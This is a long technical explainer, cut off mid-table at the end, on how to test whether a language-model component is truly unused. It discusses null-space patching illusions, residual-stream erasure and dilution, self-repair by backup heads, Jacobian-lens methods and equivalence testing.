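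Suppose a layer has two hidden units. The output matrix ignores the first and multiplies the second by 3. Input S gives the hidden state (0, 1) and input T gives (4, 1), so the first unit distinguishes the inputs and the second is always 1. The experiment copies part of T's state into the run on S, which researchers call patching:

| What is copied from T | State on S afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
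| Nothing | (0, 1) | 3 |
| The first unit | (4, 1) | 3 |
| The second unit | (0, 1) | 3 |
| Both units | (4, 1) | 3 |
| The part along (1, 1)/√2 | (2, 3) | 9 |

Patching along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output, although patching either unit or both does not. S has a coordinate of 1/√2 along this direction and T has 5/√2, so the patch adds 4/√2 times (1, 1)/√2 to S's state. This increases both units by 2, including the one that the output matrix reads.

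For a direction (cos θ, sin θ), the second unit changes by 4 cos θ sin θ = 2 sin 2θ. This is largest at 45°, where the direction contains equal amounts of the ignored and dormant parts. Makelov and colleagues prove that equal amounts maximize the effect in general. A search that rewards a direction for changing the output could therefore favor this mixture.

The same problem can arise when removing a concept vector. Suppose the state is (4, 1) and the concept vector is (1, 1)/√2. Removing everything along that vector subtracts (2.5, 2.5), leaving (1.5, −1.5) and an output of −4.5. Removing only the part that the output matrix reads leaves (4, 0) and an output of 0. The results differ because the part of the vector that the matrix ignores affects how much of the other part is removed. This can't happen when someone adds a fixed multiple of the vector, because the size of the addition doesn't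 depend on the state.

### Experiments in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found such a mixture in the hidden units of GPT-2 small's layer-8 feed-forward layer while searching for a direction that reverses the order of the two names in the Mary and John task. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the intended effect on the output. Earlier work had found that this feed-forward layer contributes little to the task.

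Patching along the full direction cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Patching along only the ignored part cut it by 0%, and patching along only the read part cut it by 13.5%, so most of the full direction's effect came from combining the two. Replacing all the layer's hidden units raised the preference by 8%. The ignored part had a length of about 0.65 and the read part about 0.75, close to the equal split that maximizes the effect.

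The researchers also examined what the layer wrote into the residual stream. They looked along the direction that the name-mover heads' attention is most sensitive to. Without the patch, the layer's output there was nearly the same for the two name orders, but with the patch it differed strongly. When the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random matrices, the search found a direction with an even larger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore weak evidence that training gave the layer a role in the task.

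One experiment in GPT-2 XL patched activations between pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching a single direction in a feed-forward layer could change the answer. The effect disappeared when the patch kept only the part of the direction that the output matrix reads, and replacing the layer's whole hidden state had a negligible effect.

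ROME edits a fact by making a small change to one feed-forward layer's output matrix. Earlier work found that these edits succeed even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored, and the matrix's null space may explain why. Makelov and colleagues built single-direction interventions that closely matched ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. Without the part in the null space, these interventions barely raised the probability of the new answer, scoring below 0.001 where 1 is complete success. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact.

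Makelov and colleagues expect this effect to be common wherever a feed-forward layer lies between two other parts of the model that pass information through the residual stream. The layer's output matrix can write in almost any direction of the stream, including the one those parts use. Its hidden units also retain some of any information in the stream. In the 2024 conference version of their paper, they report that GELU seems only to add noise to this retained information. The layer then has both the ignored and the dormant direction that the effect needs, even if it plays no part in the task.

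### Whether this is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion because the patch makes the model behave as if it had changed a feature that the layer uses, when it has activated a normally dormant pathway. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* rejects this label. It agrees that such directions will be common, but treats them as facts about how networks represent information. Natural activations vary in many directions, and there is no reason to expect that variation to avoid the null space of the next matrix.

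The reply also argues that the test for an illusion can reject a correct direction. Its example is the small network with hidden units (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃, where h₃ carries the signal. The correct direction to patch is (0, 0, 1), which splits into a read part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). When x changes from 1 to 5, patching along the full direction gives an output of 5. According to the reply, patching along the read part alone gives only 1.8, so the test would classify the correct direction as illusory.

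That calculation leaves the read part with a length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. After rescaling, the output is 5, so the correct direction passes the test. However, (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory, also passes. The network has a single output, so every direction that affects it has the same read part after rescaling, apart from its sign. This example therefore can't show whether the test works. The output matrix of a GPT-2 small layer reads 768 dimensions, so the test can distinguish directions there.

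The reply also objects that the evidence is weak, because the patch in layer 8 changed GPT-2 small's answer in only 4.2% of cases. It interprets this as a failure to find relevant structure, and it criticizes measuring the effect by the fall in the model's preference for the correct name. If the probability of that name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measured preference would fall by about 50%, but the model's answer would stay the same.

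This is a fair warning about the measure, but GPT-2 small initially favors the correct name much more strongly than that. The correct name's logit is about 3.5 higher on average, which means odds of about 33 to 1. Cutting that difference by 46.7% would reduce the odds to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one part of the model, since several parts usually contribute to an answer and three effects of this size would reverse it.

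The reply's criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and evaluated on the same single pair of facts, so training may have found a direction that only produces one particular answer. The reply recommends training on many examples and testing on new ones. The experiment with Mary and John meets this standard, because the researchers tested the direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

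The two groups' measurements largely agree. In the reply's repeat of the name-order experiment, the best direction in the residual stream after layer 8 gave the intended answer in 70% of cases, compared with 4% for the hidden units of that layer's feed-forward part. Directions found in the feed-forward layer's input and output worked in 0% of cases, while those found in the output of the same layer's attention heads worked in about 48%. These results support the view that GPT-2 small doesn't normally handle name order in this feed-forward layer.

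The disagreement is partly about how to describe the same arithmetic. In the two-unit example, the difference between T and S is (4, 0), which equals (2, 2) + (2, −2). The output matrix maps these parts to 6 and −6. One could therefore say that the layer contains two meaningful directions whose effects cancel, and that patching along only one reveals its effect. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this description is possible and that a true explanation is hard to define. They consider this description less likely because such directions also appear with random weights and it would require nearly exact cancellation in many layers.

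Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, joined Makelov and colleagues as an author on the conference version of their paper. That version still uses the term "illusion" and predicts that the effect will be common, but it adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. It recommends searching in the residual stream, through which all information from earlier layers at a position must pass, and checking how a patch produces its effect as well as whether the output changes.

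## Following the component through later layers

If a component d has no effect on a layer's output, it reaches the next layer unchanged. It continues this way until a layer uses it or writes a vector that cancels it. Meanwhile, other layers add to the residual stream, which can make d a smaller part of the total. If someone removes d, later layers may change what they write and so hide the effect of removing it.

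| What happens to d | d in the final state | Effect of removing d early |
|---|---|---|
| A later layer reads it | Usually still present | Can change the output |
| A later layer erases it | Gone | None, unless something read d before the erasure |
| The stream grows around it | Present, but a small share of the total | Often small |
| Later layers compensate for its removal | Usually still present | Small, even if several layers read d |

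### Early outputs in sorting models

In small models, researchers can follow every vector from the layer that writes it to the final prediction. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 or 32 different numbers. Some models needed only the first attention layer, while others needed both. In 17 models that needed both, the researchers checked how long the first layer's outputs remained useful.

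The researchers removed the first attention layer's output from the stream right after the first feed-forward layer had read it, so that nothing later could read it. In all 17 models, the predictions still matched the original ones at 98.5% of positions or more. They then left the first feed-forward layer's output in place through the whole second layer and removed it just before the unembedding. In 12 models, the predictions matched at 91% of positions or more. In the other five, they matched at only 2% to 47%, so the unembedding in those models still depended on that output.

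Two of the five models also behaved unusually in a separate test of what the second attention layer reads. Other models with the same vocabulary size didn't, so Gatmiry and colleagues attribute the difference to the random starting weights. Therefore, even if one model doesn't use a component after some layer, another model with the same architecture and task might.

Even in the 12 models, the removal changed some outputs: on average, they matched the originals at 97.6% of positions. If mismatches were independent, a model with that rate would output a list of 16 numbers exactly as before only about two thirds of the time.

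The path the information takes also depends on the input. In 23 models that needed both attention layers, the researchers made the first layer attend to a number of their choice, but let this change affect the output only through paths that bypass the second layer. This sometimes made the model output the chosen number when the correct next number was 1 higher than the current one, though the rate varied widely between models. It almost never did so when the correct number was 20 higher.

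Tests on random lists can easily miss such cases. With 16 numbers drawn from 1,024, the next number is exactly 1 higher in only about 1.5% of predictions. The removal could break all of these predictions, and the match rate could still be about 98.5%.

### Erasure by a later layer

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some heads and feed-forward layers might free up space in the residual stream by deleting information that later layers no longer need. Two years later, researchers found an example in gelu-4l, a model with four layers, numbered 0 to 3. One head in layer 0 writes a vector that stays in the stream at nearly full length through layer 1. Six heads in layer 2 then together write about −0.9 times that vector, leaving almost none of it.

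These heads respond to the vector itself. When the researchers subtracted it from only the input to layer 2's value maps, the erasure mostly stopped. The heads would therefore probably erase most of a steering vector added along this direction in layer 0 or 1, but they couldn't erase one added after layer 2. Deleting the direction after layer 2 would do almost nothing because little of it is left, but earlier layers may already have used it.

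Erasure can also make a component look more useful than it is. Direct logit attribution assumes that a head's output reaches the unembedding unchanged. In gelu-4l, this method suggests that the layer 0 head helps predict "State" after "I went to university at Michigan". But replacing the head's input with unrelated text did not change the estimate, and most of the head's output never reaches the unembedding.

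### A growing residual stream

A component can also keep its length and still lose influence, because normalization divides the state by its total length. When a layer adds a vector f to the state h, the new length satisfies

‖h + f‖² = ‖h‖² + 2h·f + ‖f‖²

The length therefore grows unless f points far enough against h for the middle term to outweigh the last. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes this tendency to grow as a built-in bias of adding outputs together. In Llama-3.2-1B, *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) measured an average length of 9.26 at the first recorded point and 941.86 at the last, 31 steps later, an average growth of about 16% per step.

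A component that starts out as long as the whole state would make up only 1% of the state's length by the end, so a late reader would receive it at about a hundredth of the strength that an early reader did. But the late reader may have much larger weights for that direction. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes how a disturbance changes through the layers as a product of shrinking factors from normalization and possible amplifying factors from later weight matrices. This product is not necessarily below 1.

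Some newer models limit the growth. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that divides the stream by the square root of the number of outputs added so far. If 100 outputs have equal length and are all perpendicular, their sum is ten times as long as any one of them. Beam divides this sum by ten, which keeps the stream at the original length of a single output but also shrinks each output to a tenth of its length. Each output is still a tenth as long as the stream, just as it would be without the division. After normalization the two cases are the same, so a stream of constant length doesn't mean that early components keep their influence.

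### Compensation

Removing a component that the model uses may have little effect because other parts of the model make up for it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was disabled, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this self-repair across model families and sizes, though it was incomplete, since removing a head usually still changed the logits slightly. These studies removed the outputs of heads and layers. Each output is a vector in the residual stream, so the same can happen when someone removes part of a concept vector.

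Compensation can make two parts of a model look unused when the output depends entirely on them. Suppose the output is p + b, where p is normally 1 and b is a backup equal to 2 × ReLU(0.5 − p):

| Change | p | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove p | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halve p | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Removing either part alone has no effect. Halving p does more damage than removing it, because the backup doesn't switch on until p falls below 0.5.

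*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a dormant backup can be impossible to tell from an irrelevant unit in the intact model, because both can have the same activation, the same derivative and the same lack of effect when removed. In GPT-2 small, removing the three name-mover heads that supply "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John changed the correct name's lead over the other name, normally 2.57 logits, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

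To find backups, Gong and colleagues removed each head twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranked the heads by how much the effect of removal grew. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking identified the eight known backups with a score of 0.941. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When they replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40. A search for backups therefore has to start by removing the specific component they back up.

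### Standing opposition

Later units may also constantly counteract a signal. Suppose a component adds 10 to a logit, and a later unit subtracts 7 in response to it. Removing the component before the later unit reads it lowers the logit by only 3, because the subtraction disappears too. Removing it just before the unembedding lowers the logit by 10.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains self-repair. They had four models judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the correct answer. The researchers varied the strength λ of these neurons' signal, where 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the correct answer. For most units, the result was close to a straight line:

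contribution = own + γλ

"Own" is what the unit contributes regardless of the signal, and a negative slope γ means the unit opposes the signal. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two intermediate strengths, with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. The proportion of opposing units may not be typical, because the researchers chose units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The straight line held only between the normal and the fully reversed signal.

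Under the formula, a unit can oppose the signal all along and still look like a dormant backup in the intact model. If own = 2 and γ = −2, the unit contributes 0 at the normal signal strength and 2 when the signal is gone. Partially removing the signal can distinguish this unit from a true switch. At half strength it contributes 1, whereas the backup in the table still contributes nothing. On the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed a straight line, and all seven opposed the signal.

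Both kinds of response can occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) took ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier text and removed them one at a time. Backup heads contributed more and more, while heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped doing so. The backup heads didn't respond this way when the researchers cut only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected later heads, so their response seems to depend on changes elsewhere in the model. A check of the backup heads' own weights could miss those changes.

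Normalization also contributes to self-repair, because removing a vector can enlarge everything else in the next reader's input. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found self-repair even for heads with no attention or feed-forward layer after them, where only the final normalization could cause it. In experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined.

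### Splitting the stream around the predicted token

The cases so far follow one vector at a time. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) divides the whole residual stream into four perpendicular parts and compares the effects of disturbing each one. It reports measurements on 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and its main interventions are on the ten instruction-tuned models.

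| Part | What it contains | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| P | The unembedding direction of the token the model predicts | 1 |
| D | The directions outside P along which prompts differ most | 2 to 12 |
| S | The directions along which they differ most after removing P and D | 4 to 16 |
| F | Everything else | Thousands |

D, S and F differ in how much the states vary between prompts. Guda describes their order as increasing distance from the prediction, but all three are perpendicular to the predicted token's direction.

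A single disturbance early in the network changed the output far more when applied to F than to D or S. Shuffling F's coordinates and randomly flipping their signs, which preserves F's length, changed the next-token probabilities by an average KL divergence of 2.8 nats, where zero means no change. Rotating D at random changed them by only 0.052 nats. Across the experiments, shuffling F had 50 to 1,000 times the effect of disturbing D or S.

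That effect is a total over thousands of dimensions, so it is weak evidence about any one of them. In a model of width 4,000, 2.8 nats averages about 0.0007 per dimension. The 0.052 nats for D, spread over about four dimensions, averages 0.013, or 18 times as much. This division is crude because the effects of individual dimensions needn't sum to the total. Still, a particular component in F may have no effect even though F as a whole is essential.

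The model may still use D even though rotating it once has little effect. The rotation turned D by about 102 degrees, but by the second-to-last layer, D was back to within 2 degrees of its usual direction in all seven models without mixture-of-experts layers. Guda interprets this as repair by later layers, but the angle alone can't distinguish repair from dilution as the stream grows. If later layers added exactly what they normally add, and this made D 50 times longer, the remaining error would be less than 2 degrees.

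Guda rotated each part at about 70% of the network's depth, and repeated this at every generated token, to give later layers less opportunity to correct the disturbance. The prompts were story openings. The experiment also included the 33 to 51 directions in F that varied most between prompts. The table shows how many tokens stayed the same before the first difference, and how often the model gave a different kind of response, such as writing advice instead of a story.

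| Part rotated | Unchanged tokens, average | First token changed | Different kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.17 | 64.0% | 42.3% |
| S | 5.63 | 28.2% | 8.8% |
| Most variable part of F | 6.52 | 23.1% | 6.5% |

Rotating S or the most variable part of F usually left the first token unchanged, so a test of the next token alone would often have found no effect. The delay doesn't show that the model had stored these directions for later use, because Guda repeated the rotation at every token, and at each one a small disturbance could change a close choice between tokens.

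In another experiment, Guda replaced F at each step with its value from the previous token. In all ten models, every response had changed by the second generated token. Most of F has little influence on which token the unembedding favors, but later layers evidently depend on its current value.

### The Jacobian lens

Disturbing thousands of directions one by one would take too long, but derivatives can show how sensitive the final states are to all of them at once. The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced, averages these derivatives. For layer ℓ, it computes

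J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here, h_ℓ,t is the state at token position t in layer ℓ, and h_final,t′ is the final state at the same or a later position t′. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. Each derivative includes every route through the later layers, so J_ℓ describes how those layers, taken together as one reader, respond on average to very small changes.

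Multiplying J_ℓ by the unembedding gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding a small amount of a token's direction to the state raises that token's logit, on average, at the current position or later ones. The lens can also translate a state into words. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies it to Qwen3.6-27B on a text about the thud of a boot connecting with a sphere. At a middle layer, the lens gave "football" and "soccer", while applying the unembedding directly gave mostly punctuation and fragments.

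The 2026 study that introduced the lens used it to split concept vectors, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It approximated each vector with a combination of 16 token directions, which accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and they swapped the chosen sport for another inside the model. The new sport was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped along the part captured by the token directions, but in only 5% when they swapped along the rest of the vector.

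Even that 5% came through later layers, which apparently read the large part and wrote the concept back into the stream as the other part, in a form that the model could name. When the researchers held the relevant token directions at their normal values throughout the model, the large part's effect fell to zero.

The model does use the large part, however. When it read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped the token direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model identified the passage as French. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have used information about the language from outside the swapped direction. Someone who tested only the model's answers to questions about the language could wrongly conclude that it didn't need this other information.

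### Which directions later layers amplify

The same study measured how strongly feed-forward layers respond to the token directions. It fed each direction into the next feed-forward layer and compared the length of the output with that for random directions. The ratio was about 1 through roughly the first third of the network, rose to about 10 in the middle layers, and fell again near the end. For directions that individual neurons write, the ratio stayed near 1 throughout.

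A ratio of 1 means an average response, so the layer responds even to those neurons' directions. The test also feeds the layer a direction on its own, without the rest of a natural state. Other parts of the state determine which neurons are active, and the researchers caution that the real response may depend on context.

They also looked for attention heads that relay the token directions from one position to another. From the weights alone, they selected the 1% of middle-layer heads that amplified these directions most and changed them least. They then set those heads' outputs to zero, and did the same with random heads from the same layers:

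| Measurement | Relaying heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 words from the lens that stay in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Next-token predictions that change | 5% | 2% |

Removing the relaying heads changed next-token predictions little but sharply reduced how often the model reported an injected concept. The researchers added a concept to the model's states while it read a question, then asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The intact model reported the concept in 54% of cases, compared with 9% without the relaying heads. Removing random heads didn't reduce the rate. Testing only on ordinary text would have badly underestimated the relaying heads' effect.

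### A few position pairs dominate the average

J_ℓ combines many pairs of positions. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured each pair's sensitivity as the sum of the squared entries of its Jacobian. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total, and this concentration increased in later layers.

The strongest pairs followed two patterns. In one, a state mainly affected the final state at its own position or one nearby. In the other, particular positions affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones. Yan and colleagues could improve the lens by using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the highest sensitivity.

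This may make the lens better at finding words, but it is risky when checking whether a component is unused. Because the total for a pair combines all directions, a pair with a high total may ignore d, and one with a low total may respond mainly to d. Information that the model stores for one later question can also contribute almost nothing to the average, like the effect of a gate that rarely opens.

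### Effects that cancel in an average

A component's average effect on the output can be zero even when the model uses the component on every input. Suppose d represents a positive opinion in a review, and the output is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". If the prompt asks whether the review is positive, adding d raises the output by 1. If it asks whether the review is negative, adding d lowers the output by 1. When the two questions are equally common, the average effect is 0, so d lies in the null space of the averaged Jacobian even though the model uses d to answer both.

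Yan and colleagues prove that if the states follow a normal distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best straight-line prediction of the output. For y = x², with x normally distributed around 0, the derivative is 2x, which averages to 0, and the best straight line is flat. But moving x from 1 to 2 still raises y from 1 to 4. An average Jacobian of zero therefore means only that a straight line can't capture the dependence.

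Squaring the effects before averaging them prevents the cancellation. In the review example, the result is (1² + (−1)²)/2 = 1. In general, the average of ‖Jd‖², where J is the Jacobian for one input, is zero only if Jd = 0 at every input in the test. The largest value is also worth reporting, and both figures cover only very small changes.

### Models that can reread earlier outputs

In a standard transformer, each layer receives only the running sum of earlier outputs. If one layer writes d and a later one writes −d, later layers cannot recover d from the stream at that position. Attention residuals keep every earlier output separate, and each layer receives a weighted sum of those outputs, with weights it learns to set.

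If a layer gives a weight of 0.9 to an earlier output d and 0.1 to another earlier output −d, it receives 0.8d, whereas an ordinary sum would give zero. Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, also let different groups of coordinates use different weights, so a layer can recover part of an early output and leave out the rest. Their models predicted text better than standard ones at all three sizes they trained from scratch, with a loss of 2.754 compared with 2.894 at one billion parameters. In such models, even if a component has disappeared from one layer's input, a later layer may still read it from the original output.

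## Testing the claim by intervention

Weights and derivatives can suggest that a component is unused, but confirming this requires changing the component and running the model. The result applies only to the readers, inputs, positions and sizes of change tested, so the experimenter should choose these before seeing any results. Testing ten layers, four sizes and five outcomes gives 200 results, and someone who picks among them afterwards can nearly always find one close to zero.

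The inputs should include texts on which the model is likely to use the component, such as reviews if the component comes from a sentiment vector. The sizes tested should go up to the largest that anyone will use in practice. The outcome should be a number, such as the change in the gap between two logits, with a stated margin within which a change counts as negligible.

### Removing the component and adding it

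Removing a component from natural activations tests whether the model uses it, while adding it tests whether it could have an effect. The two tests can disagree for a dormant direction, because natural activations have no component along it to remove, but adding one may still have an effect.

Let u be the unit vector along the component, and let c = h·u be the state's coordinate along it. Each intervention gives this coordinate a new value:

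| Question | Intervention | New coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model need the component to be there? | Delete it | 0 |
| Does the model use its variation between inputs? | Replace it with its average | Average of c over natural texts |
| Does the model use its value on a particular input? | Swap it | Value of c from another text |
| Could steering along it change the output? | Add s units | c + s |

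Suppose the component c ranges from 9 to 11 in natural texts, with an average of 10. Deleting it moves each state by 9 to 11 units, outside the range of natural states. Replacing it with the average moves each state by at most 1 unit. If only deletion has an effect, a later layer probably depends on the constant offset of 10 but not on the variation around it. Neither test shows what adding 50 units would do.

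Removal should also be tried at partial strength, since backup components may switch on only when the removal is nearly complete.

### Sweeping the size

A sweep should run from very small changes to the largest planned one, in both directions. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated states after layer 2 toward a chosen direction, keeping their length fixed, and measured how far the state near the end of the model moved. Small rotations barely moved it and larger ones moved it more, so a test limited to small changes would make almost any direction look unused.

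An earlier study, *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), gradually changed one prompt's state into another's. The output changed little for most of the way and then changed sharply, usually at a single boundary. These boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training, so a test with small changes may be even less informative for those models.

An intervention's effect can also disappear at one particular strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves, for a simplified model, that increasing the steering strength first raises most tokens' probabilities and then lowers them. The probability of such a token returns to its starting value at some strength, and a test at only that strength would find no effect on it. The strength at which the probability peaks also varies with the context. Testing several strengths in several contexts makes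 it unlikely that every measurement will miss the effect for this reason.

Rotating the state keeps its length constant but, like adding a vector to it, shrinks the original state's contribution to the reader's input. A 30° rotation multiplies that contribution by 0.87.

### Comparing with other directions

Random vectors of the same length as the component show how strongly the model responds to an ordinary change. These vectors also affect the output, so a component must have much less effect than they do to count as unused. A single random direction is a poor baseline because sensitivity varies widely between directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured changes in the output distribution and found that sensitivity was about 70 times as high in the most sensitive directions they tested as in the least sensitive.

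They also built a stricter control direction by averaging 30 differences between the states of randomly paired texts. This direction follows the natural variation of the activations but doesn't represent any particular concept. Another check is to swap the component's value between natural texts, which uses only values that the model produces.

The experiment also needs a change that should have an effect, such as adding the part of the concept vector that the readers respond to. If that change has no measurable effect either, the measurement is probably too insensitive. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) included such a control when comparing ways of routing tokens through a model. Five similar designs had nearly equal losses, while a sixth, different design had a clearly lower loss, so the measurement could detect a real difference.

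### Measuring from activations to behavior

The most sensitive measurement is the change in what later layers write to the residual stream. The stream carries the added vector d forward even if d doesn't affect any layer's output, so the experimenter subtracts d from the difference between the new and old states. If the result is zero after every layer, d has not changed what any layer writes. It may still change the logits through the final normalization and unembedding, so the experimenter needs to check those too.

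The next measurement is the change in the logits, after subtracting any shift that is equal for all tokens. KL divergence, the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all tokens, then summarizes the change from the original output distribution p to the new distribution q. KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens. If a token has a probability of 0.0001 and its logit rises by 2, the token becomes more than seven times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0004. This change may matter if the token begins a harmful answer, so the largest logit changes are worth reporting as well.

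KL divergence is also useful for finding side effects. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* measured it on 50 prompts unrelated to the concept being steered.

Rated behavior is the coarsest measurement. People or another model score the generated texts for a quality such as politeness. These ratings are closest to what users care about, but they can miss changes that would matter in other contexts. If an intervention has no measurable effect on the ratings, that supports a claim only about the rated behavior, not about the layers that produce it.

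### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out an effect of exactly zero. A small or noisy experiment often can't rule out zero, even when the effect is large. An equivalence test instead checks whether the data rule out every effect outside a stated margin.

Suppose the margin is ±0.1 for the average change in a logit gap. Two experiments find the same average change, with the same spread between prompts, a standard deviation of about 0.47:

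| Prompts | Average change | 90% confidence interval | Significantly different from 0? | Equivalent within ±0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | −0.22 to 0.32 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.025 to 0.075 | Yes | Yes |

The small experiment finds no significant difference but can't rule out an effect of 0.3. The large one detects an effect and shows that the effect is negligible on average by the chosen standard.

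The usual method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out changes of −0.1 or lower and one to rule out changes of 0.1 or higher. If each test allows a 5% error rate, both pass exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. When the true average effect is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires roughly (2.93 × standard deviation/margin)² independent prompts, or about 190 in this example.

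Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, show that an experiment with few runs can have little chance of establishing that two methods are equivalent. An earlier comparison of two training methods found scores within 0.006 of each other, but with only two training runs per method. Given how much the runs varied, this comparison had about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence within 0.01. An 80% chance would have required twelve runs per method, even if the methods were equally good.

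Their analysis also shows that more test items can't replace more training runs when the claim is about a training method. Similarly, a thousand prompts can support a claim about one trained model, but a claim about all models with its architecture requires several trained models. Prompts that differ only in a name provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated texts.

### Choosing the margin

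The choice of margin can determine whether a test finds equivalence. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, five of ten pairs of designs were equivalent within a loss of 0.02, and all ten within 0.03. Someone who has already seen the results can choose the margin that gives the answer they want. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions, set its margin of 7 percentage points after the main results were known, so it labels that analysis exploratory.

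A good margin has a justification. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared two kinds of probe and set its margin at twice a tolerance it had measured between layers. For a steering vector, the margin might be the largest change that would not alter a user's decision.

If no margin was fixed in advance, a report can still give the smallest margin that the data support, which is 0.075 in the experiment with 1,000 prompts. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) takes this approach because it had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for trivial effects to become statistically significant. This margin bounds the effect, but readers must judge whether the bound is small enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explicitly separates the bound from that judgment and treats a wide bound as inconclusive.

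### Effects on individual inputs

Effects on individual inputs can cancel when averaged, as in an averaged Jacobian. If the changes in the experiment with 1,000 prompts follow a normal distribution, about 83% of them exceed 0.1 in magnitude, so the model does respond to the component.

To test a claim that the model ignores the component on every input, we count the inputs where the change exceeds the margin. If there are none among n independently chosen inputs, we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 inputs. A test of that size could easily miss a component that matters for one input in a thousand.

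The direction of each change is also informative. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports both the average effect and the share of inputs on which steering moves the outcome in the wrong direction.

### What a Jacobian at one input can show

A Jacobian J at one input can disprove a claim that a component d has no effect there, because a nonzero Jd means that sufficiently small changes along d affect the output. Even a zero Jd doesn't establish the claim for changes of a useful size.

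Shafran and Geva used automatic differentiation to calculate Jd without computing the whole matrix. The product predicts the first-order change in every logit. Comparing the prediction with the changes measured after small perturbations helps check that the code works. As the perturbations grow, the gap between the predicted and measured changes shows where the first-order description fails.

Derivatives are most useful for screening many candidates. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) uses gradients to estimate each neuron's effect, because measuring the effects exactly would take a separate run per neuron, and it modifies the gradients to improve the estimates. *Output-Aware Block Influence* (2026) uses averaged Jacobians to decide which layers to delete from a model. Any part of a layer's output in the Jacobian's null space adds nothing to that layer's score. However,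 the effect of removing that part is zero only to first order, and deleting a layer is a large change. Testing a single component at several intervention sizes takes little compute, so there is little reason to rely on the derivative estimate.

### An exact linear map for one input

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, constructs a linear map that reproduces a model's output for one input with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Despite this accuracy, the map's null space doesn't contain what the model ignores.

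The method treats each operation as an input-dependent matrix multiplied by the input, then freezes the matrix at its current value. It freezes the divisor in normalization, the attention weights in attention, and the nonlinear factor of the activation function in feed-forward layers. This makes the whole model linear, with one matrix for each input token.

A single SiLU neuron shows why the frozen map doesn't predict the response to a change. SiLU multiplies x by 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At x = 2 this factor is 0.881, so the frozen map is 0.881x. The ordinary derivative there is 1.091, because the factor also changes with x.

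| x | True output | Frozen map | Estimate from the derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
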